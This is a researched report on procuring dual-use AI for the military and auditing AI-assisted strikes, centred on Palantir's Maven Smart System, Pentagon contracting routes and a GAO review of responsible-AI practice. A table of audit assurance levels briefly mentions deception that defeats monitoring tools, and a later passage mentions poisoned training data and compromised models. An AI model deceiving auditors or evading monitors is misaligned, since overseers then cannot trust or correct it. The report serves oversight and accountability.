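# Dual-use AI in defence procurement and the auditing of AI-driven military decisions

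## What dual-use military AI is and what an audit of it must show

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence with both civilian and military uses. Much of the AI that armed forces now want comes from the commercial technology sector, and several governments are changing their purchasing rules to get it sooner. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) attribute this hurry to rivalry between the United States and China, recent wars, and industry lobbying. They cite a January 2026 memo in which the head of the US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Pentagon or, by the Trump administration, the Department of War) told his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

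A government that buys such a system needs to know whether it works, whether its use is lawful and, after a bad strike, what part it played. An audit is the formal way to find out. Someone other than the people responsible checks whether a system or a decision met a stated standard, using evidence that the auditor can inspect. Testing is narrower because it measures only how a system performs (official documents abbreviate the full process as TEVV, for testing, evaluation, validation and verification). An auditor also asks whether the result was good enough and whether the people in charge acted on it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a paper on auditing software, points out that an audit can cover past behaviour as well as present, which is important when investigating a strike.

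### What civilian and military customers share

Sometimes both groups use the same product. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a face-recognition service on them. Police forces use it to look for suspects. Clearview also offered it to Ukraine, where the likely uses include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints.

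In other cases, different products share the same underlying model. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or its customers adapt to many tasks. The most common kind is the language model, which produces text. The Pentagon's accountants, for instance, use tools from xAI, the company behind the public chatbot Grok, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). Those tools presumably rest on the same family of models as the chatbot. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers make versions for particular customers, including government agencies, and that these may have different guardrails, the built-in limits on what a model will do. Tests of the public chatbot therefore may not show how the government's system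 behaves.

Finally, civilians and soldiers can share a cloud, meaning storage and computing power that a company rents out from its data centres. For example, Israeli military intelligence used Microsoft's commercial cloud, which a later section discusses. The provider may know how much storage a customer uses but very little about what the customer keeps in it.

### What the systems do

Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of "military AI" in general is close to useless, because a fault in one type of system often has no equivalent in another. This seems clearly right for auditing, since what the auditor has to measure depends on the type of system.

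A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends options, such as targets, to a person who formally decides. Titan, a truck that Palantir equips for the US Army, takes in data from many sensors and helps soldiers find targets without a cloud connection. An auditor has to study the people who use such a system as well as the software, because they may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

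Systems that collect and analyse intelligence are less directly involved in the use of force. The company Primer says the software it sells filters intercepted radio traffic, picks out Russian speech, translates it and summarises it in a few bullet points. The concern is that a model not trained on a local dialect may flag a harmless regional expression as suspicious.

Under US policy, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Such weapons have existed for decades, including the well-known Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar stations. A newer example is a module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones that lets a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. The main question about such weapons is how reliable they are.

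These types overlap. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite images, radar and social media posts into intelligence, but it also sends alerts and recommendations that could lead to a strike. Wood and colleagues observe that an analysis tool and a targeting tool can make the same mistake with different consequences. An auditor who accepts the label "analysis" may therefore apply too weak a standard.

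The most important standard comes from the law of war. Those who plan an attack must distinguish civilians and civilian buildings from fighters and military targets, and may attack only the latter. They must do everything feasible to verify what they are attacking, and if in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian. An auditor therefore cannot judge a strike by its result alone, since a commander may hit a family home after taking every feasible step, or hit a barracks without checking anything. The auditor needs to know what people knew at the time, including what the software showed them.

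### How armed forces buy, and why software does not fit

Military procurement, the process by which armed forces acquire what they need, varies from country to country. Goussac and Boulanin nevertheless find six phases in a typical cycle:

1. assessment of operational requirements (what must the forces be able to do?);
2. specification of technical requirements;
3. exploration of supplier options and solicitation of tenders;
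4. evaluation, negotiation and selection;
5. contract and delivery management;
6. review.

Hardware suits a process in which officials write requirements, a manufacturer builds to them, and testers check the finished product against them. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and the first aircraft arrived in 2011, a period long enough for each of these steps. A conventional missile or vehicle also behaves predictably given the same inputs and conditions, so its test results still apply months later.

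AI developers train a model, test it, retrain it on new data and release it again, and what users learn from one version changes what they ask of the next. Requirements, testing and delivery therefore happen at the same time rather than one after another. Representatives of Palantir and of Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, told a British parliamentary committee that product timelines in their sector run to weeks or months. Some suppliers offer "AI as a service", in which the customer pays for continual updates, usually through a cloud, and so never has a finished product to accept or reject. The step-by-step method already served complex software badly in the 1980s, which led the software engineer Barry Boehm to propose a "spiral" of repeated development rounds.

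Ukrainian military units buy directly from the online marketplace of Brave1, a state-run programme. Its catalogue has more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and surveillance systems. Suppliers reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, though Goussac and Boulanin found few public details of how it works.

### Three moments for a check

Before signing a contract, the programme office (the team that runs the purchase) should ask whether the forces need AI for the task and whether the supplier's claims hold up. It needs a requirement precise enough for a product to fail it, the supplier's results and the method behind them, and a chance to run the system on the office's own data. If it lacks the skill, it can bring in an independent tester, who needs the same things. A losing bidder may also go to court, but the judge will want the procurement file and will mostly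 ask whether officials followed the rules of the competition.

The supplier knows more about the product than any of these people and has the strongest reason to present it favourably. Brundage and colleagues recount a warning from aviation, where two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The US regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts, and in internal surveys 39% of the employees who were meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

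The contract also determines what evidence will exist later. It can require the supplier to keep logs, announce updates and let outsiders inspect the system. A government that does not include these terms will have little leverage to demand them after an accident.

Before a military fields an AI system, meaning it hands the system to units for real operations, the best people to check it are testers who do not answer to the programme office, whether they work in the ministry or at an outside firm. They need the exact version and settings that the units will receive, and conditions that resemble war, including jammed signals and an enemy trying to fool the sensors. A supplier's figures can sound impressive but give testers little useful information. The South Korean maker of the Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues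 calculate is less than ten hours of film at cinema speed. A tester would want to know what the frames show. Government lawyers need similar technical detail for their legal review of new weapons, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing and senior officials' approval for autonomous weapons. A later section covers both.

Goussac and Boulanin stress that simulations and trials give only a partial picture of how a machine-learning system may fail. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues more broadly that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after deployment.

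**After use**, many more people can carry out checks, but their evidence is very unequal. Commanders hold after-action reviews, in which a unit goes over its own mission. An inspector general, a watchdog inside a government department, can investigate a particular failure but needs the operational records and the right to question staff. A legislature's audit office, such as the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), more often examines whole programmes and needs contracts, plans and test reports. Courts need evidence that the parties can put before them, and much of it may be classified. The supplier can search its own service records but may have no right to open the customer's data. Outside investigators, such as journalists and human rights groups, usually start with none of this and work from satellite images, weapon fragments, witnesses and leaks. These often show what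 a weapon struck but seldom why someone chose the target.

In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) propose that AI systems should produce detailed audit trails and that operations rooms should keep a logbook, like a pilot's, of every order and instruction concerning those systems. Investigators of an alleged war crime could then use these records to reconstruct events. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal paper, argues that auditors inside an agency may lack independence or share the blind spots of the team under review, and looks to GAO and the inspectors general to supplement them.

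### Why a financial audit works, and where AI strains it

The most familiar kind of audit is the financial audit. It works when the auditor and the organisation accept the same accounting standard, the organisation keeps complete records, and an independent auditor has access to those records. Even then, auditors check only a sample of transactions and offer "reasonable assurance". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that this is not a guarantee and cannot rule out fraud.

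An audit fails if any one of its conditions is missing. The Pentagon's auditors, for example, have an agreed standard and a legal mandate but still cannot reach a verdict. Its inspector general, DoW OIG (2026), issued a "disclaimer of opinion" on the accounts for the 2025 financial year because the department could not supply sufficient reliable evidence. A disclaimer means that the auditor declined to judge the accounts, not that it found fraud. The department has never had a clean opinion, as GAO told Congress in *DOD Financial Management* (2026), and in November 2026 it failed for the ninth year running, although 14 of its 25 reporting units passed. The Straits Times reported that the department has 149 financial management systems, with some technology built on 50-year-old code. A department that struggles to document its spending may well also struggle to document which version of a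 model suggested which building as a target on a given night.

Auditors can also lose their independence. Brundage and colleagues recall that the energy company Enron, before its collapse, paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing a large client and could end up auditing work it had helped design.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the term *auditability* for the features of a system, and of the organisation around it, that make an audit possible. Military AI falls short on all of these features.

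The standard is often too vague to apply. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, but an auditor cannot fail a system as unreliable until someone says how many errors are too many. Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. That would help, but auditors could never decide from a number alone whether an officer took feasible precautions in a particular case.

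A log can show that a model marked a building as a target, but engineers often cannot explain how the model got from the image to that result. The log is also of little use unless it identifies the model's version. Even when the model stays the same, the system around it can change through a new filter, another data source or different standing instructions, which Brundage and colleagues call *configuration drift*. Any of these changes can alter behaviour, so an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

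Access is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the armed forces classify the operation and the supplier treats the model as a trade secret. An inspector with security clearance may still have no right to examine the model, and the supplier's engineers may never learn how the military used it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* explores how to address the supplier's secrecy with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its software without revealing anything else. The method suits narrow statements, such as that a certain test took place, but is less suited to broad claims, such as that the system distinguishes civilians from fighters.

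### What rigorous outside access would mean

The fullest description of such access comes from a civilian proposal. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues set out how independent auditors could examine the companies that build the most capable AI models. They define four levels of assurance and state what auditors would still miss at each. They also give their own rough estimates of the costs.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
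|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, safety records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and decisions | Deception that defeats the monitoring tools; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
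| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the time of writing, they placed the best existing practice at level 1 and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Auditors at level 1 largely accept the company's statements without verifying them, so when an official announces that outsiders have tested a model, the test may have relied on the company's own account.

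Much of the proposal deals with the conflict between access and secrecy, drawing on business practice. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on devices that the company monitors. The board, and in some cases the regulator, would read the full report, and the public would get a summary. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Findings would apply only under stated conditions, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would lapse when those changed. The proposal does not settle how auditors should be paid. It favours arrangements in which companies neither choose nor pay their own auditors, and calls for urgent research into alternatives.

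Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of this kind before they buy AI for high-stakes fields, including defence. A military buyer would learn from such an audit, for instance, whether the delivered model is the one the testers saw. But the proposal covers developers and deliberately leaves out organisations that only deploy or integrate someone else's model, as most armed forces do. Brundage and colleagues also warn that safe components can combine into an unsafe system. A military customer adds its own sensors, maps, target lists and operators, and an auditor at the developer's offices would see none of them.

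## Buying the Maven Smart System as a commercial product

US commanders use Palantir's Maven Smart System to find targets, choose weapons and order strikes. The Pentagon pays for it by the licence, much as a company pays for office software. It grew out of Project Maven, which Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started in 2017 for a much narrower purpose. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed far more than analysts could watch, so Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, wanted computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to review the footage first. The project's initial budget was $70 million, according to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*.

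Google was the main early partner, but it declined to renew its contract in 2018 after its employees protested against military work. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, says Cukor had hoped Google would provide a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot and take its coordinates for a strike. After Google left, he called Palantir and pitched the idea.

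The Army's 18th Airborne Corps then developed the system with software companies in a series of exercises. At Fort Liberty in North Carolina in the summer of 2020, a program scanned satellite images, proposed a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it. When they did, the program sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Two years later, US staff were using Maven to pass locations of Russian forces to Ukraine.

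In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract for Maven worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that it would cover thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling, the most it may spend, to nearly $1.3 billion. For the 2027 financial year alone, it has asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. During the war with Iran, which took place between those months, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. NATO also has its own version of the system.

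On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", with its own long-term line in the defence budget, by the end of September. He also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the Pentagon's AI office. In a memo obtained for DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), he wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". By then US forces had used the system in thousands of strikes. In August an official would say only that the department was still evaluating its options for the programme, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

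### From image to strike

The fullest public account of how Maven works is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pieced together from demonstrations, Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documents. A strike on a newly found target goes roughly like this:

1. The system gathers data onto one map. The sources include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals, phone locations and social media. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using 179 of them in 2024.
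2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.
3. A user reviews the label and, with a few clicks, turns the detection into a proposed target.
4. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft, launchers and munitions that could hit it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel.
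5. The request goes to the chain of command for approval, and a user orders the strike.
6. Analysts study new images to assess the damage.

Before Maven, Stanley says, staff did this work in eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand.

Language models came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, onto classified networks through its own AI platform, and Claude became the model behind Maven's language tools. Users can question it about documents they upload or build assistants for particular tasks. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models can also suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. (The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove Claude, in a dispute that a later section covers.)

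Accounts differ on how closely Claude was involved in choosing targets. Manson says that language models do not find targets in images but speed up the surrounding steps. Military Times reported in March 2026 that Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. CSIS describes neither function. If the Military Times report is right, auditors should be worried. The written justification is one of the first documents an investigator would ask for, and it might show very little of the officer's reasoning because a model wrote it.

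Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax. By that account, Maven is a decision-support system, but how much human approval means depends on how long people have to think. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises and reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If those 20 people shared the work equally and nobody checked anyone else's decisions, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

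Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding as a result. She offers no measurement of that erosion, but one would expect it from automation bias.

### How accurate it is

According to the Kyiv Independent's summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, soldiers correctly identified a tank in various kinds of imagery 84% of the time. Maven's rate was closer to 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Journalists often cite the 84% and 60% figures more broadly, as the rates at which human analysts and Maven correctly identify objects. Military Times, for example, repeated the numbers two years later as Maven's accuracy for objects overall.

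Even for tanks, a single percentage doesn't show how often the software puts a yellow box around something that is not a tank, which is what a lawyer would most want to know. A system that misses four tanks in ten but never mistakes a bus for one is poor at finding tanks but fairly safe for bus passengers. A system that finds every tank but also flags buses is more dangerous, though it could score better on a test that contains only tanks.

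Other published figures mostly show that performance depends heavily on the setting. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the algorithm in the original pilot scored about 80% on people, vehicles and types of building within a week in its first combat trials. The review *Point, click, destroy* cites Manson's book for a drop from 70% success in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people were harder to distinguish against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine the models performed poorly with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets, and engineers retrained them overnight on new satellite images. In a 2021 Air Force experiment separate from Maven, a targeting system scored about 25% in real conditions, while its stated confidence was 90%.

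Maven has presumably improved since 2024. CSIS writes that its performance has risen dramatically "by all accounts", but gives no newer accuracy figure. The best-known public test predates Claude's addition to the system, the war with Iran and most of the current users. CSIS also maintains that Maven speeds up targeting without loss of rigour, but the evidence it offers concerns speed and staffing.

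Better computer vision would also not correct a wrong database entry. If an outdated record lists a building as a barracks, the software can locate the building perfectly and still direct a missile at the wrong target. Preliminary findings suggest that roughly this happened at the school in Minab, which a later section discusses.

### The case for buying quickly

"You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Cukor said, and the Maven exercises are probably the best evidence for his view. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The developers built, tested and gathered feedback in 90-day cycles timed to coincide with exercises, some with live fire. The contract let the Army set goals instead of fixed requirements, so the team could change direction when something failed. An outside contractor, ECS Federal, added and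 dropped software firms. At least 21 companies took part, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. When soldiers noticed that a change in weather had made an algorithm worse, they told the developers, who improved it.

The step-by-step procurement described in the previous section probably could not have done this. A requirement written in 2017 for reading drone video would have produced software that did that very well but little else. Ordinary contracts also impose accounting duties that deter firms without a department for government paperwork, including many of the firms with the best AI.

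But Probasco's study is limited evidence for buying this way across the whole department. Her interviewees had built or used the system, and the general who championed it judged progress by how efficiently the unit found and struck targets, not by how many it chose wrongly. The exercises also depended on leading officers who understood operations, AI and contracting, an unusual combination Probasco calls "trilingual". Most of today's 100,000 users will have no such officer nearby. The Army has been preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators, and its training lead admits in the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* that instructors are hurrying to keep up with the fielding.

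Some suppliers also faced more competition than others. ECS Federal could replace a company whose algorithm disappointed, but Palantir has remained the main industrial partner since it took over from Google. In 2025 the Army merged its 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and Feinberg's memo moved the Maven contracts into that agreement.

### What the government gives up

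The main critics of these arrangements are Amos Toh and Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that also campaigns. In *The Business of Military AI* (2026), they argue that the Pentagon has traded away information it needs, starting with pricing data.

Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act in 1962 after revelations that defence companies were overcharging. Where competition is too weak to set a fair price, a supplier with a large enough contract must disclose its cost and pricing data, such as labour costs and invoices for similar sales. It must also certify that the data are accurate, complete and current. If they are wrong, the government can have the price adjusted. Congress has since raised the contract threshold from $100,000 to $10 million and exempted firms that do not usually work for the military.

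A further exemption covers commercial items, on the reasoning that a company with many customers cannot overcharge one of them for long. That reasoning suits laptops, but in the 1990s Congress widened the definition to include products "of a type" that the public uses, even if their makers had developed them mainly for armed forces. The Pentagon has applied this exemption to Maven licences. Palantir sells similar data tools to companies that manage supply chains, but those customers do not need to handle classified intelligence or assign missiles to targets, so a contracting officer looking for a market price will find few comparable products.

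Toh and Ayoub's examples of abuse come from hardware, such as Honeywell doubling the price of a Chinook helicopter engine after the engine gained commercial status. These examples do not show that Palantir has overcharged for Maven. Cost data would probably also be less useful for judging the price of software than the price of an engine, since a software company can spread its development costs over many customers and supply one more licence for very little. Still, a buyer with a single supplier and no cost data would struggle to tell whether it is paying too much. Toh and Ayoub also give a reasonable answer to the complaint about paperwork, which is that the act requires figures a company already tracks and the company can claim back the expense of complying.

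The Pentagon buys much of its newer AI through other transaction agreements, which Congress created in 1989 to attract universities and other unusual partners to prototype work. These agreements are exempt from the rules on certified cost data and the laws that require competition. According to GAO, spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google received agreements worth up to $800 million in total to develop military uses of their models.

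Agreements of this kind have a poor record of bringing in new firms. Most of the money has gone to the largest traditional defence companies, which can qualify because the law defines a "nontraditional" contractor so loosely. The Army's augmented-reality headset, a Microsoft project worth up to $22 billion, also failed under such an agreement. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing it. Most soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical impairment, and by then the project had cost about $1.5 billion. The contract form did not cause this omission, because it allowed officials to define such measures. It also allowed an audit, but the auditors arrived after most of the $1.5 billion had been spent.

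Under a third route, the commercial solutions opening, officials invite proposals to solve a problem and treat whatever they buy as commercial. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, has told the department to use either this route or other transactions by default when it buys software, rather than as an exception for a particular product.

Access to a system's technology and data matters more than price to anyone who has to investigate a strike. Under other transactions, suppliers have more freedom to keep the intellectual property in technology that the government paid them to develop, and Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Pentagon always has the data it needs to monitor how such systems perform. Sources also differ on who owns Maven. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, describes the platform as government-owned, while Stanley has called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service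 product". They may differ because "Maven" refers to both the government programme's computer-vision models and the Palantir platform that displays their results. An inspector might have the right to examine only one of these.

The best evidence that suppliers withhold technical information comes from inside the Pentagon. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings Silicon Valley firms into military projects, asked its suppliers to fill in worksheets on topics such as how they evaluated performance and prevented manipulation of their models. In a 2022 review, the unit found that companies tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked suitable staff and tools to check the answers and relied on suppliers to monitor themselves. In 2025 the unit removed the guidelines behind the worksheets from its website.

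### The 2025 overhaul and the official software route

In November 2025 the Pentagon announced an overhaul meant to put its whole purchasing system on a "wartime footing", with a mandate to "accept more risk". The Pentagon blamed the Truth in Negotiations Act for delays, promised to apply it less, and said market competition would control cost and quality.

Competition can do this while a buyer is choosing between products, but it does much less once 100,000 people depend on one of them. The Pentagon discovered this on a smaller scale when it set out to replace Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily bring in another, because connecting a model to classified systems takes so much work. Hegseth has also halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of major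 weapons, which makes Feinberg's promise of rigorous standards harder to keep.

A programme office that wants to buy AI carefully can still consult the Pentagon's written guidance. The Software Acquisition Pathway has been the standard route for custom software since 2020, and it replaces fixed requirements with repeated releases and regular contact with users. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the pathway's rules include guidance for officials on handling software that contains AI.

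They invented two programmes and took both through the planning stage on paper. One, partly modelled on Project Maven, combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other is a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each they asked whether the pathway and its supporting documents gave usable instructions on five matters. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it contained a direct requirement or trigger, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if it offered nothing meaningful. The targeting system received these ratings:

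| Matter | Rating | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and rights to it | Partial | Origin of the training data, quality of the labels, versions of each dataset |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, provided that officials find the supplementary AI guidance |
| Security and traceability | Partial | Which data, model and settings went into each release |
| Upkeep after delivery | Partial | How far performance may fall before retraining or fresh approval |
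| Human oversight | Partial | A checkpoint to confirm that operators can supervise and override the system |

For the flight planner, the same guidance was generally sufficient. This comparison is the most useful part of the design, since it suggests that the gaps come from AI rather than from the pathway being too loose in general. Testing received a good mark, but the detailed advice is in separate documents from the Pentagon's AI office, and a team that overlooks them may test a model as if it always gave the same output for the same input.

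The study examines only policy, so it cannot show how real programmes behave. Only one of the two researchers, the one with experience of defence purchasing, assigned the ratings, and nobody repeated them independently. The study's hypothetical system runs on equipment near the front, and a programme office is responsible for maintaining it. Lugo and Davis note that the Pentagon's large Palantir awards are instead built around licences and platforms. Maven's managers may have kept better or worse records than the pathway requires.

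The gap in traceability matters most when a failure is later investigated. Lugo and Davis warn that without a record linking each release to its data, model and settings, officials may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software exploit, poisoned training data, a compromised model or a faulty outside component. They propose an AI branch of the pathway, with a compulsory annex on training data, written triggers for retraining and for reverting to an earlier version, and a record of what went into every release. These requirements are compatible with a 90-day cycle, since developers who replace a model every few months need most of these records themselves, if only to undo an update that goes wrong.

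## What congressional auditors found in the Pentagon's AI projects

Lugo and Davis could show gaps in the Pentagon's written guidance, but not how people in real programmes use it. The best public evidence on that comes from GAO, the audit office of Congress. In a performance audit, GAO takes a question from legislators, gathers documents and interviews, compares its findings with a standard and recommends changes. It cannot enforce its recommendations, so a department may agree with one and not carry it out for years.

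In 2024, senators working on the annual defence bill asked GAO to review how the Pentagon was implementing and overseeing its guidance on "responsible AI". GAO published the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026.

### The principles and the tenets

The Pentagon wrote its standard in stages. In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted the department's five ethical principles for AI. No other military had adopted such principles before, according to CDAO's *Responsible AI*, a web page of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, issued a memo with six "foundational tenets" for putting the principles into practice:

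- **Governance:** bodies and procedures that oversee AI across the department.
- **Warfighter trust:** training, testing and real-time monitoring, so that soldiers know how far to rely on a system.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** tools and guidance for managing risk from development onwards.
- **Requirements validation:** responsible AI written into what the military asks a system to do.
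- **Ecosystem:** cooperation with allies, industry and universities.
- **Workforce:** recruiting and training people who understand AI.

MeriTalk reported that Hicks also set up a Responsible AI Working Council of colonels and civilians of similar rank and told it to draft a plan. The Department of Defense (2022) published the plan as the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. It divides the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigns each to a part of the department.

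The Pentagon reasoned that good testing and clear rules should speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use machines they don't trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University similarly told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as AI that works in operations.

In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the tenets are a memo and not a department instruction, although the department has signalled that its staff should implement them. A programme manager who ignored an instruction would be breaking a rule, whereas ignoring the tenets would give GAO something to criticise but probably wouldn't stop the project.

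### Ten projects out of 378

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten parts: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and the agencies for defence intelligence, satellite imagery and countering weapons of mass destruction. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 AI projects, and CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher.

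EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that all ten projects had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet. Nine had guidance that established, or began to establish, an oversight body, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. This progress is encouraging but mostly on paper, since a document that creates a review board doesn't show that the board has ever rejected anything.

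Six of the ten officials said their offices had identified risks in using their systems in operations. A team that looks for risks ought to find some, and identifying them is part of following the tenets. The four offices that had identified none may deserve more attention, unless their projects were too new. Czyz told NPR that some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

Four officials indicated that their projects had not met the memo's requirements tenet, though news reports differ on what they said. According to KJZZ, they said their projects' requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which could mean that the two conflicted. EconoTimes reported them as saying that no requirements matched the tenets, which sounds more like an omission. The gap matters because testers and suppliers work from the requirements. If soldiers need a targeting tool to show its confidence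 level for each detection, but nobody writes that down, a supplier can leave the feature out and still fulfil the contract, and a tester has no grounds for failing the product.

Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven said someone would. "Don't know" may be an honest and harmless answer for an early prototype, but the decision can't wait until the system reaches units, because monitoring needs logs, staff and access to the supplier's software, and a programme office has to arrange much of that in the contract.

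Two written responses described obstacles that a local office could not remove on its own. The Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where much of the most sensitive work is probably done. The Air Force reported that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. An official using such a model can promise to monitor its outputs but has little chance of explaining why they changed.

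### The office in charge

The Pentagon leaves most of the work to its services and agencies, while CDAO provides policy, tools and advice. CDAO replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, and its head at first reported directly to the deputy secretary. A memo of 14 August 2025 moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts feared the change would create new bureaucratic obstacles to AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. But Andrew Mapes, the office's acting deputy head, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that unified leadership of the department's innovation bodies let the department move much more quickly.

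CDAO is supposed both to promote AI and to make sure that others use it responsibly, which is a more awkward problem for auditing than the debate over how fast it can deliver AI. Feinberg's March 2026 memo added to this conflict by also moving oversight of Maven to CDAO, because an office with its own flagship product is poorly placed to judge strictly whether the department is going too fast.

CDAO has lost staff, though it has kept its name. Its head, Douglas Matty, left in December 2025 for the Golden Dome missile defence project, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported, and Mapes led the office until Cameron Stanley took over. CDAO has also closed its chief technology officer's directorate, which had a budget of more than $340 million in the 2024 financial year. An official told DefenseScoop that the closure had "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates have their own technical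 staff, but would not say what happened to the closed directorate's employees and responsibilities.

GAO found the most serious staff shortage in CDAO's Responsible AI Division. A 2023 memo authorised ten positions there, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three, or one for every 126 known AI projects, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. The ratio somewhat overstates the problem because the services and agencies have their own responsible AI leads, but those leads need the division's help.

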